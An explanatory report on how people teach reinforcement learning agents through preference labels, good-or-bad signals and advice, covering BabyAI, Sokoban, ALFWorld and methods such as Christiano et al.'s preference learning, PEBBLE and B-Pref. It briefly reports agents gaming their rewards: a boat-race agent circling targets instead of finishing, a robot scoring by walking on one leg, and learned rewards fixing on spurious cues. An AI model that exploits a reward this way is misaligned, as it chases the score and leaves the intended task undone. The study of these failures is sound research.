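# Preferences, advice and good-or-bad signals: how people teach sequential decision-making agents

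## The three kinds of feedback and the tasks they are tested on

A sequential decision-making agent is a program, sometimes controlling a robot, that completes a task through a series of actions. Each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. Examples of such tasks include playing chess, crossing a maze and tidying a kitchen. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward.

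Normally a designer writes the rule that produces the reward, which is easy for winning or losing a game but hard for most other tasks. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an agent in a boat race that earned its highest reward by hitting special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. A person who watches the agent can supply what the rule leaves out by choosing the better of two attempts, marking behaviour as good or bad, or telling the agent what to do.

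The idea goes back to 1959, when John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that people could instruct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that early methods learned directly from human rewards, suggested actions and critiques, and that two groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers later used preferences to fine-tune language models so successfully that people now often treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a synonym for learning from preferences.

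### A key and a door

In an example task, an agent must open a locked yellow door in the east wall of a room of 8×8 squares. A yellow key lies near the south wall. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door if the agent carries the right key) and done. The room, its objects and its rules make up the environment. The state is the situation at one moment, including the agent's square, the direction it faces and whatever it carries. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, written as a function π(s, a) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

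In one attempt, the agent walks straight to the door and toggles it at step 8. Nothing happens because the agent has no key. It wanders, picks up the key at step 57, and is halfway back to the door when the attempt ends at the 64-step limit. The whole sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, and any shorter piece of it is a segment.

BabyAI, a family of grid worlds with tasks like this, gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × n/n_max for succeeding after n steps, where n_max is the step limit, and 0 for failing. With a limit of 64 steps, opening the door at step 20 would earn 1 − 0.9 × 20/64 ≈ 0.72. The attempt above earns 0, as does one in which the agent spins on the spot for all 64 steps.

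Such a reward leaves the agent with the problem of credit assignment: working out which earlier actions a later signal is about. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how slow this can be. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, its estimate of the reward still to come, and after each step it adjusts that number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. If every Q starts at zero, only the final toggle gains a positive value the first time the agent opens the door, because every earlier step brought no reward and led to a state whose actions still had a value of zero. If the agent then repeats the same path, each success moves the value one step further back. In a 20-step solution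 where the agent picks up the key at step 8, the pick-up first gains value on the thirteenth success. Faster algorithms exist, but they also need successes, and a wandering agent rarely succeeds.

The difficulty persists for agents with prior knowledge. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a language model that practised five kinds of BabyAI task for 1.5 million steps. It mastered going to objects and picking them up, but found no robust strategy for opening a locked door, which required finding the right key and learning what "toggle" does.

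### Three ways to teach from the same attempt

A teacher watching the failed attempt knows that the agent should have fetched the key first. She can express this in a preference label by comparing the attempt with another in which the agent never touches the key, and marking the first as better. Her label only ranks the two failed attempts and does not mean that either was good.

She can also give binary signals, each of which rates one action or attempt on its own. She might mark the toggle at step 8 as bad and the pick-up at step 57 as good, or mark the whole attempt as bad. Or she can give advice about what the agent should do. Advice may name an action ("turn right"), a waypoint (a square on the way to the key), or a subgoal ("get the yellow key"). She may also write advice after the attempt for the agent to use in the next one.

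| Format | What the teacher responds to or specifies | Absolute or relative | Past or future | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Two attempts or segments | Relative | Past | "This attempt was better than the one without the key" |
| Binary signal | One action, segment or attempt | Absolute | Past | "Bad", for the toggle at step 8 |
| Advice | An action, waypoint, subgoal or plan | Absolute | Future | "Get the yellow key first" |
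| Demonstration | A complete performance by the teacher | Absolute | A model for future attempts | The teacher steers from the key to the door |
| Correction | Something the agent did, with an improved version | Relative | Past, with a replacement | "At step 8, turn round instead of toggling" |

The distinction between absolute and relative feedback follows Metz and colleagues, who class binary critique and demonstrations as absolute, and preferences and corrections as relative. The distinction in time comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), which separates guidance about future actions from feedback on past ones. The boundaries are not always sharp, since a written suggestion draws on a past attempt but concerns the next one.

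How much credit assignment remains depends on what the teacher judges. A single "bad" for the whole attempt covers the useful pick-up along with the useless toggle. Marking individual actions avoids this but requires many more marks. Kaufmann and colleagues describe fine-grained feedback as easier to learn from but often tedious or impractical to give. It is also hard to time because people react late. A "bad" meant for the toggle may arrive while the agent is already turning away, and, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, the person may have meant one state or the whole sequence leading to it. Advice about the next action largely avoids this problem, provided it arrives in time. A subgoal such as "get the key" still leaves the agent to find the actions that reach it.

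A teacher who gives absolute marks has to keep a steady standard across hundreds of attempts. This is difficult because walking to the door may look good when the agent can barely move and bad once it has learned to fetch keys. If she compares attempts, she can judge them against each other instead. *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* (2021), an article in The Gradient, adds that some choices can be judged only once the whole attempt is over. A detour, for example, may turn out to be the shorter and safer route. But Kaufmann and colleagues note that people struggle to compare attempts when starting conditions or tasks vary, and both vary in BabyAI.

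Demonstrations require more of the teacher, who must be able to do the task. The simplest way to learn from them is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded action in each recorded state. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe its main weakness in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Small errors take the agent into states that the teacher never visited, where it has no action to copy and makes more errors. For example, a teacher who always fetches the key first never shows what to do at a locked door without the key. A correction or advice given in that state would supply the missing information. The DAgger algorithm asks the teacher for the right action in states that the agent itself has reached, which puts it somewhere between demonstration and advice.

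### "Advice" and "binary feedback" in the literature

Researchers define these terms differently. Najar and Chetouani found that earlier authors used "advice" for if-then rules, preferences between actions, evaluations, instructions and, occasionally, demonstrations. Their own definition covers any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without performing the task, which includes good-or-bad marks and preference labels. In this report, "advice" means only information about what the agent should do, and "feedback" means any kind of teacher input.

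The word "binary" is used for two kinds of feedback. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses "binary preference feedback" for a choice between two trajectories. Kaufmann and colleagues use "binary critique" for marking one piece of behaviour as good or bad, and "binary comparisons" for choosing between two. Both kinds of feedback have two possible values, but they support different conclusions. A teacher may prefer the first of two attempts and still think both are bad, and marking both as bad would not show which is worse. Below, "binary signal" always refers to a good-or-bad mark on one thing, and a choice between two things is always called a preference label.

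### The most that one answer can convey

Information theory gives a rough way to compare the formats. If a teacher has n possible answers, one answer conveys at most log₂ n bits. A two-way choice or a good-or-bad mark therefore conveys at most 1 bit. Naming one of seven actions conveys at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and naming one square in the 8×8 room conveys at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

Information adds up across actions, so a mark on each of 20 actions could carry 20 bits, and a demonstration of 20 actions could carry 56. A common criticism of preferences is that each answer carries little information. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) objects that users must watch two whole trajectories to supply at most one bit. Adding a third option, "no difference", raises the limit only to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

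These figures are maximums. An answer conveys that much only if all possible answers were equally likely beforehand and the teacher makes no mistakes. The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer. If an agent fails 95% of its attempts, a good-or-bad verdict on the next one conveys 0.29 bits on average, because "bad" was almost certain. Errors reduce the information more than one might expect. A teacher who presses the wrong one of two buttons one time in ten conveys at most 0.53 bits per press.

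The number of bits in a piece of feedback does not measure how useful it is. A teacher who names a square conveys up to 6 bits, but this removes most of the difficulty of the task if the key lies there and does not help if the square is an arbitrary patch of empty floor. The agent must also be able to interpret the answer. BabyAI's small instruction language contains 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible sentences, so choosing one of them could in principle carry 64 bits, but an agent that has not yet learned what "key" means cannot use them.

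The count also leaves out how many situations an answer applies to. "Turn left" applies to one state and perhaps a few similar ones. A few hundred preference labels can train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly the teacher would score behaviour. The training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates choices to underlying scores. The reward model can then score attempts that the teacher never saw, which partly makes up for how little information each label carries. However, Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and others in which reward models trained on comparisons misidentified the cause of the teacher's choices. If every preferred attempt in the key-and-door room happened to end near the south wall, a reward model could learn to give high scores for standing near the south wall.

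### Counting the cost

Researchers compare feedback formats to find which has the best feedback efficiency, meaning performance gained per unit of teacher input, and the answer depends on the unit they choose.

Studies of preference feedback usually count the labels the teacher gives. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which pairs of segments to show the teacher, reached nearly 100% success on a door-locking task with 250 labels, while competing methods needed 1,000 or more. The comparison is fair because every method received the same kind of input, but it does not show how many preference labels are equivalent to a piece of advice.

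*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022) addresses this with the advice unit, which counts every input from a supervisor as one, whether it is a hint or a numerical reward. The paper acknowledges that the assumption of equal effort per input is "certainly not true for real-world supervision", names human time and effort as the real target, and checks its main result against the time people spent. In the key-and-door room, the difference in effort would be large, since a preference label may mean watching two attempts of 64 steps each, while naming the next action may take one look at the grid. Minutes of human time capture this difference better, but they miss boredom and mental strain, which only user studies can measure.

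Whether demonstrations require less human input than rewards can depend on what counts as one input. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to go to a named object in a single room containing other objects. Behaviour cloning needed 148,500 to 193,200 demonstrations to reach 99% success, while reinforcement learning needed 903,000 to 1,114,000 attempts, roughly six times as many. But a demonstration on this level contains about five actions on average. If each demonstrated action counts as one input, and so does the success-or-failure verdict on each reinforcement learning attempt, behaviour cloning needed roughly 750,000 to 970,000 inputs, nearly as many as reinforcement learning.

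Environment steps are counted separately from human labels. The grid world underneath BabyAI runs at over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop, so steps take almost no time, and it is worth practising longer there to save human labels. That may not be true on a physical robot. When a language model does the teaching, its use is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes, and reading two long trajectories takes far more tokens than reading one current state.

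### Why a program often plays the teacher

At five seconds each, those 903,000 verdicts would take a person about 1,250 hours, to teach a task that a small child could do. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that teaching by real people would become realistic only after at least a thousandfold improvement, which would cut the 1,250 hours to about 75 minutes or less.

Researchers therefore often use a simulated teacher, a program or model that supplies feedback in place of a person, partly to reduce cost. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest other reasons: people answer after a delay, vary in reliability and need a suitable interface. A simulated teacher also lets an experimenter rerun a study with the same teaching policy and change only the feedback format.

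A program with access to the environment's true reward can label preferences by adding up the reward over each of two segments and choosing the one with the higher total. BabyAI includes a bot that breaks the instruction into subgoals, keeps them in a stack and searches for the shortest path to each. The bot can demonstrate a whole task or suggest the next action from any state. It tracks which squares the agent has seen, so it uses only information that exploration could have revealed.

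Language models can also give preferences. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) has a model choose between trajectories written as text. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), agents that learned from a language model's comparisons of observations averaged 89.93, against 86.3 for agents that learned from human-designed rewards. The paper does not conclude that rewards from language models are generally better, because an expert can always add more knowledge to a reward function.

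Results obtained with a simulated teacher depend partly on how that teacher behaves. In the easiest BabyAI level that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues studied this way, an agent needed 8,400 to 12,400 demonstrations from the bot to reach 99% success, but only 1,500 to 2,100 from another trained agent on the same task and in the same format. This is probably because the trained agent had the same neural network design as the learner, which made its behaviour easier to copy. Timing had a similar effect: when the bot supplied demonstrations for tasks on which the learner had just failed, 1,700 to 1,900 were enough. A figure such as "8,400 demonstrations" therefore reflects the teacher and how it was used, as well as the format. Only an experiment with people can show whether they would do better or worse than the bot.

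### BabyAI, Sokoban and ALFWorld

Most of this research uses small artificial worlds for practical reasons. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that a grid world has few states, which keeps experiments fast, and is simple enough for people to teach without special knowledge.

**BabyAI** places the agent in one room or in a 3×3 maze of rooms, with balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. Each task comes with an instruction, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". The original platform has 19 levels of rising difficulty. Instructions often leave out steps, so an agent told to reach an object may first have to find a key and unlock a door.

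The agent sees only the 7×7 block of squares in front of it, and cannot see through walls or closed doors. By default it receives this view as numbers that encode each square's object, colour and state. A text version, BabyAI-Text, describes the view in sentences such as "You see a yellow box 2 steps left and 1 step forward". The agent has the same seven actions as in the key-and-door room, though many later studies drop "done" and keep six, so naming an action conveys at most 2.6 bits. The agent succeeds if it carries out the instruction within the step limit, which a program checks. The platform is still in use; *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) trains agents on it to study how they represent language.

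**Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can push a box but never pull one, and can push only one at a time. A small position in the usual text notation, with # for a wall, @ for the player, $ for a box and a full stop for the target, looks like this:

```
#######
#     #
# @$ .#
#     #
#######
```

The actions are moves up, down, left and right, and the player succeeds when every box stands on a target. Here two moves to the right solve the puzzle. If the player instead walks below the box and pushes it up, the box ends up against the top wall. The player can't get behind it to push it back down, and the target is not on that row, so the puzzle can no longer be solved. The player can keep moving for another hundred steps without knowing this. Sokoban is therefore a hard test of credit assignment, since a verdict at the end doesn't show which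 push was the mistake. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, includes a version with four boulders as the boxes and four fountains as the targets.

**ALFWorld** is a set of household tasks described in text. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it by pairing a visual household simulator with a text-game engine, so an agent can practise in text and then act in the simulated rooms. The six kinds of task are placing an object, placing two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. There are 3,553 training tasks and two test sets, one with 140 tasks in familiar rooms and the other with 134 in rooms the agent has never seen.

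An attempt opens with a line such as "You are in the middle of a room", a list of what is there (armchair 1, coffeetable 1 and so on) and a task, such as "put a pillow in armchair". The version in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) has ten text actions: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. Most of them need an object or a place, so the agent chooses among many more than ten commands. If 32 commands were available, naming the right one would give the agent up to 5 bits of information.

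The environment confirms a successful command with a message such as "You put mug 1 on desk 2". It returns "Nothing happens" when a command fails, whether the agent misspelled an object or tried something impossible. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the same mistake, because the failure message gives it nothing to learn from.

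An agent succeeds in ALFWorld only by meeting the whole goal, such as putting a heated potato on the countertop. ALFWorld gives no reward along the way, as *TCPO* (2025) notes, but researchers can still compute a partial score from the goal's conditions. The potato goal has three: something has been heated, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. An agent that puts a cold potato there fails the task but scores one third.

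## Choosing between two clips: learning from preferences

Nobody can watch every step of an agent that practises for millions of steps, so preference learning trains a reward model on a limited number of human choices between two clips. Most later work builds on the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach behaviour that a person can recognise but not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like a human's.

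### Acting, asking and refitting

The method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of short segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips.
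3. The system refits the reward model to the person's answers.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. The two clips usually start from different states.

Most of the teachers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to settle near-ties by how high the centre was. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They then had to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they had seen.

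With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length for which this was true. Single frames would have needed many more comparisons to give the same results.

People have to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the agent later reached states that the labels did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over.

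### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into rewards. Let R(A) be the predicted return of clip A, meaning the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the probability that one beats the other.

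Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −[ μ(A) ln P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) ln P(B ≻ A) ]

Here μ(A) and μ(B) are 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if they chose B, and ½ each for a tie.

Suppose the predicted returns are 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If she does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If she prefers B, it is −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13, and if she calls a tie, it is 1.13. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an answer changes the model. The slope is 0.12 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the unexpected one, so the unexpected answer has about seven times the effect.

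Returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the returns matters. The answers therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero before the policy learns from them.

A label covers a whole clip and does not identify the step that made the clip better. That step has to be inferred by fitting a single reward model to many labels. If people keep preferring clips in which the agent picks up the key, even when the clips they are compared with differ in other ways, a high reward for picking up the key fits the labels best.

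With the plain formula, one slip can outweigh dozens of correct answers. If the predicted returns differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong button, the loss is about 10. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of any answer at 0.05 or more and the loss at 3.0 or less.

### Which pairs to ask about

To choose which pairs of clips to show people, the system trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

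Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that clip A wins. The answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the average is the same, but each model predicts that the clips are about equally good, and the answer will probably improve the models little.

Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation of how useful a question would be. On some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

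### Results with 700 and 5,500 labels

The researchers tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. For comparison, they used a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. With 1,400 labels from the simulated teacher, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The authors suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

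Human labels ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it learned more slowly but eventually came near that level. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never reached it.

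On most games, 5,500 labels from human teachers worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because people made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run disagreed, and they worked at uneven rates, so that many labels covered similar situations. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained by people did better than the standard algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

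These comparisons between people and the simulated teacher are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, and one of the authors supplied the human labels for two of the robot tasks.

People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment with people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. In the Atari runs, the 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contained 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million steps the agent practised. The authors estimated that 5,000 labels would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

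The researchers also used preferences to teach behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 labels, which one researcher gave in under an hour.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, which in principle contains more information. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

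### Getting more from each label

The method wastes labels in two ways. An untrained agent moves at random, so the first clips show little worth comparing. The reinforcement learning algorithms were also "on-policy", meaning that they learn only from the current policy's experience and discard the rest. They therefore avoid learning from rewards assigned by an outdated reward model, but they learn slowly.

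Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, address both problems. Before anyone gives a label, their agent explores for 10,000 steps with a reward for novelty:

r = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s is the current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. The further the agent gets from familiar states, the larger its reward, so the first clips show varied behaviour. The agent then stores all its experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, so an off-policy algorithm can learn from old experience repeatedly.

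On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well with 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher (a program that follows a fixed rule) as the same algorithm did with the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 labels, performed worse than the same method's algorithm did with the true reward. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards improved performance a lot, and the initial exploration improved it further. Choosing uncertain pairs also helped on Quadruped but made no difference on the two simpler tasks.

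Moving objects with a robot arm took far more labels. The label budget was 2,500 to 10,000 for tasks such as closing a drawer or opening a window, and 25,000 to 50,000 for the two hardest tasks. At four seconds each, 25,000 labels would take a person about 28 hours.

When the authors did the teaching themselves, they needed far fewer labels. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment, although nobody measured the two backflips on a common scale. With 200 labels, the authors also corrected a two-legged robot that had learned to earn the maximum score by walking on one leg.

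### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

The scripted teacher in PEBBLE never makes mistakes. For *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built scripted teachers that each depart from perfect answers in one way. Their general formula adds two parameters to the Bradley–Terry model: β, which sets how reliably the teacher chooses the better clip, and γ, which sets how much weight early steps receive.

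| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1 | Always chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | 10% error rate | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the choice |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skip | Reward threshold | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
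| Equal | Difference threshold | Calls a tie if the totals are close |

When two clips have returns of 3 and 1, the Stoc teacher gives the wrong answer 12% of the time. When the returns differ by only 0.2, it is wrong 45% of the time. The Myopic teacher gives the last seven steps of a 50-step clip more than half of the total weight.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods worked fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Stoc and with Mistake, whose error rate was only one in ten. A standard remedy, training the model towards slightly less certain labels, barely helped.

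On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. Forcing a teacher to choose between two nearly identical clips produces a label that is correct but exaggerates a trivial difference.

All four tasks give the agent some reward at every step, so a scripted teacher can easily compare two clips by their total reward. In the key-and-door room, where the only reward comes at the end, almost any two short clips would both total zero, and the Oracle could not rank walking towards the key above spinning on the spot.

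### Comparisons that only steer exploration

In all these methods, the answers define what the agent tries to achieve, so a consistent error by the teacher becomes part of the goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using comparisons only to decide where the agent explores. Its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), is for tasks where the agent must reach a particular state, such as a place in a maze.

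The teacher sees two states that the agent has already visited and says which is closer to the goal. A Bradley–Terry model turns these answers into an estimated distance f(s, g) between any state s and the goal g. In each attempt, the agent returns to a promising state, called the "breadcrumb", and explores at random from there. It picks the breadcrumb with probability proportional to exp(−α f), so it ignores the teacher when α = 0. When α = 1, a state at an estimated distance of 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one at 3.

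People can be especially helpful in a maze because straight-line distance is misleading. A dead end may lie right beside the exit, and someone who can see the whole map will know that a square further away is a better place to continue from.

The policy learns separately, through "hindsight relabelling", which does not use the teacher's answers. If an agent sets out for the exit but ends up in a side corridor, its trajectory is still a valid example of how to reach that corridor. The agent relabels the attempt with the place it reached and learns to reproduce the actions. A wrong answer from the teacher may waste the agent's time by sending it to an unhelpful part of the maze, but it does not turn that place into the goal.

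This lets teachers answer carelessly and only now and then. Torne and colleagues collected comparisons from more than a hundred non-experts through a website, and their agents learned multi-stage navigation and object-handling tasks in simulation. They also trained physical robots.

Asking the teacher often keeps the distance estimate up to date, so the agent spends fewer steps exploring in the wrong direction, but it uses more labels. Frequent questions therefore suit a slow physical robot better than a fast simulator. Teachers can also express less with this approach than with a learned reward. They can show where the agent should end up, but not, for example, that it should walk on two legs on the way.

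### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

The Bradley–Terry formula, as used above, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were.

Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the exit. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

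Their alternative uses regret, which measures how much an agent loses by not acting optimally. If V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s, and chance plays no part in the task, then

regret = V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V*(end)]

Suppose both clips start five steps from the exit, where V* = −5. In the first, the agent takes two steps towards the exit and reaches a state with V* = −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, it takes two steps away and reaches a state with V* = −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of total reward, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98 that a person prefers the first clip.

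The two models can also give opposite predictions. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet hitting it, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second shows better driving.

Knox and colleagues support the regret model with a proof and an experiment. They prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always identifies a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. Preferences based on total reward can fail to do so, for example when the teacher never makes a mistake, because the answers then show which clip is better but not by how much. They also collected people's preferences about behaviour in a grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the total-reward model did, and the rewards learned with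 it led to policies that better matched people's interests.

However, a person has to recognise a good decision to judge regret, and the researchers accept that this is less likely when the teacher lacks expertise. For example, a novice at Sokoban may not notice that a push has made the puzzle unsolvable. Regret is also harder to compute because V* depends on the reward function that the system is trying to learn, so the researchers had to approximate it.

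Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they had seen, so they may have come closer to adding up rewards than untrained people would.

The older formula may also work when its assumption is false. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by total reward. The system then learns each action's "optimal advantage", which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. An agent that maximises the sum of these values will still choose the best action every time. However, the zero point is undetermined, so the learned values may all be shifted upwards. Even poor actions can then earn a positive reward,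 and the agent can gain by prolonging the attempt.

Both models give the same prediction when two complete attempts start in the same state and chance plays no part, because V*(start) is then the same for both attempts and V*(end) is zero. Many comparisons of whole attempts meet these conditions, including some of the preference pairs used to train language-model agents.

### Crowd labels and recent label requirements

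Scripted teachers make it easy to count labels, but the counts may not apply to people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, cite earlier work in which scripted and human labels often disagreed. They built a labelling platform and collected answers from crowdworkers for 30 tasks, covering about 15 million steps of recorded behaviour. After filtering out unreliable labels in two rounds, they trained agents on the recordings without further practice in the environment. These agents were competitive with agents trained on carefully designed reward functions. Ordinary crowdworkers can therefore supply usable preferences, at least after filtering and when the recordings already contain reasonable behaviour.

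The number of labels needed has kept falling on some tasks, as SENIOR's 2025 door-locking result shows. Work from 2026 has focused on making each question more informative.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities that matter, such as speed, care or hygiene, and compare two attempts on each. This helps when an overall verdict would be arbitrary. When a robot moves toast onto a plate, for example, one attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another succeeds by grabbing it with the gripper. For this task, people gave more than 1,477 labels on 295 pairs, about five per pair. Each label took about half as long as an ordinary preference because people watched the videos only once per pair, so each pair took roughly two and a half times as long in total.

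On four tasks with a physical robot, the method beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. The advantage was less clear in one of the simulations, where the robot had to put two objects into containers. There the method succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for a system given the same number of ordinary preference labels, and the difference was within the margin of error.

Another approach is to ask the question that should reduce the system's uncertainty most. Suppose half of the reward functions it still considers possible give clip A a 90% chance of winning, and the other half give it 10%. The answer then provides about 0.53 bits of information on which half is right. If all the reward functions give A a 50% chance, the answer provides no information about which is right.

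In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) create new situations for this purpose. Their system picks several possible reward functions, works out the best trajectory for each, and looks for the pair of trajectories that best distinguishes the reward functions. It also alters the environment, such as by changing the terrain on a delivery robot's route from grass to gravel, so that the possible preferences lead to visibly different paths. In simulations and a user study, it learned people's preferences more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort.

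In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from a few demonstrations and identify what the teacher neglected in them. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The system then asks about pairs that differ in that respect and tells the teacher what to focus on. In simulations with few questions, this method of choosing them improved results by up to 30.8% over standard question selection. In a user study, the choice of questions and the guidance on what to focus on each helped, and they worked better together.

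Both systems are efficient partly because they make the strong assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed in advance, such as the distance to a person or the length of a path. A few answers can be enough to estimate a handful of weights, whereas the reward models of 2017 had to learn from the labels which features mattered.

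## Saying good or bad as the agent acts: TAMER, COACH and policy shaping

A teacher can watch the agent act and press one button for "good" and another for "bad", rather than compare clips afterwards. The learning algorithm then needs an assumption about what a press means. "Good" could be a score for the action, a comment that the agent is doing better than usual, or a statement that the action was right. TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are each based on a different one of these meanings, so they learn different things from the same press.

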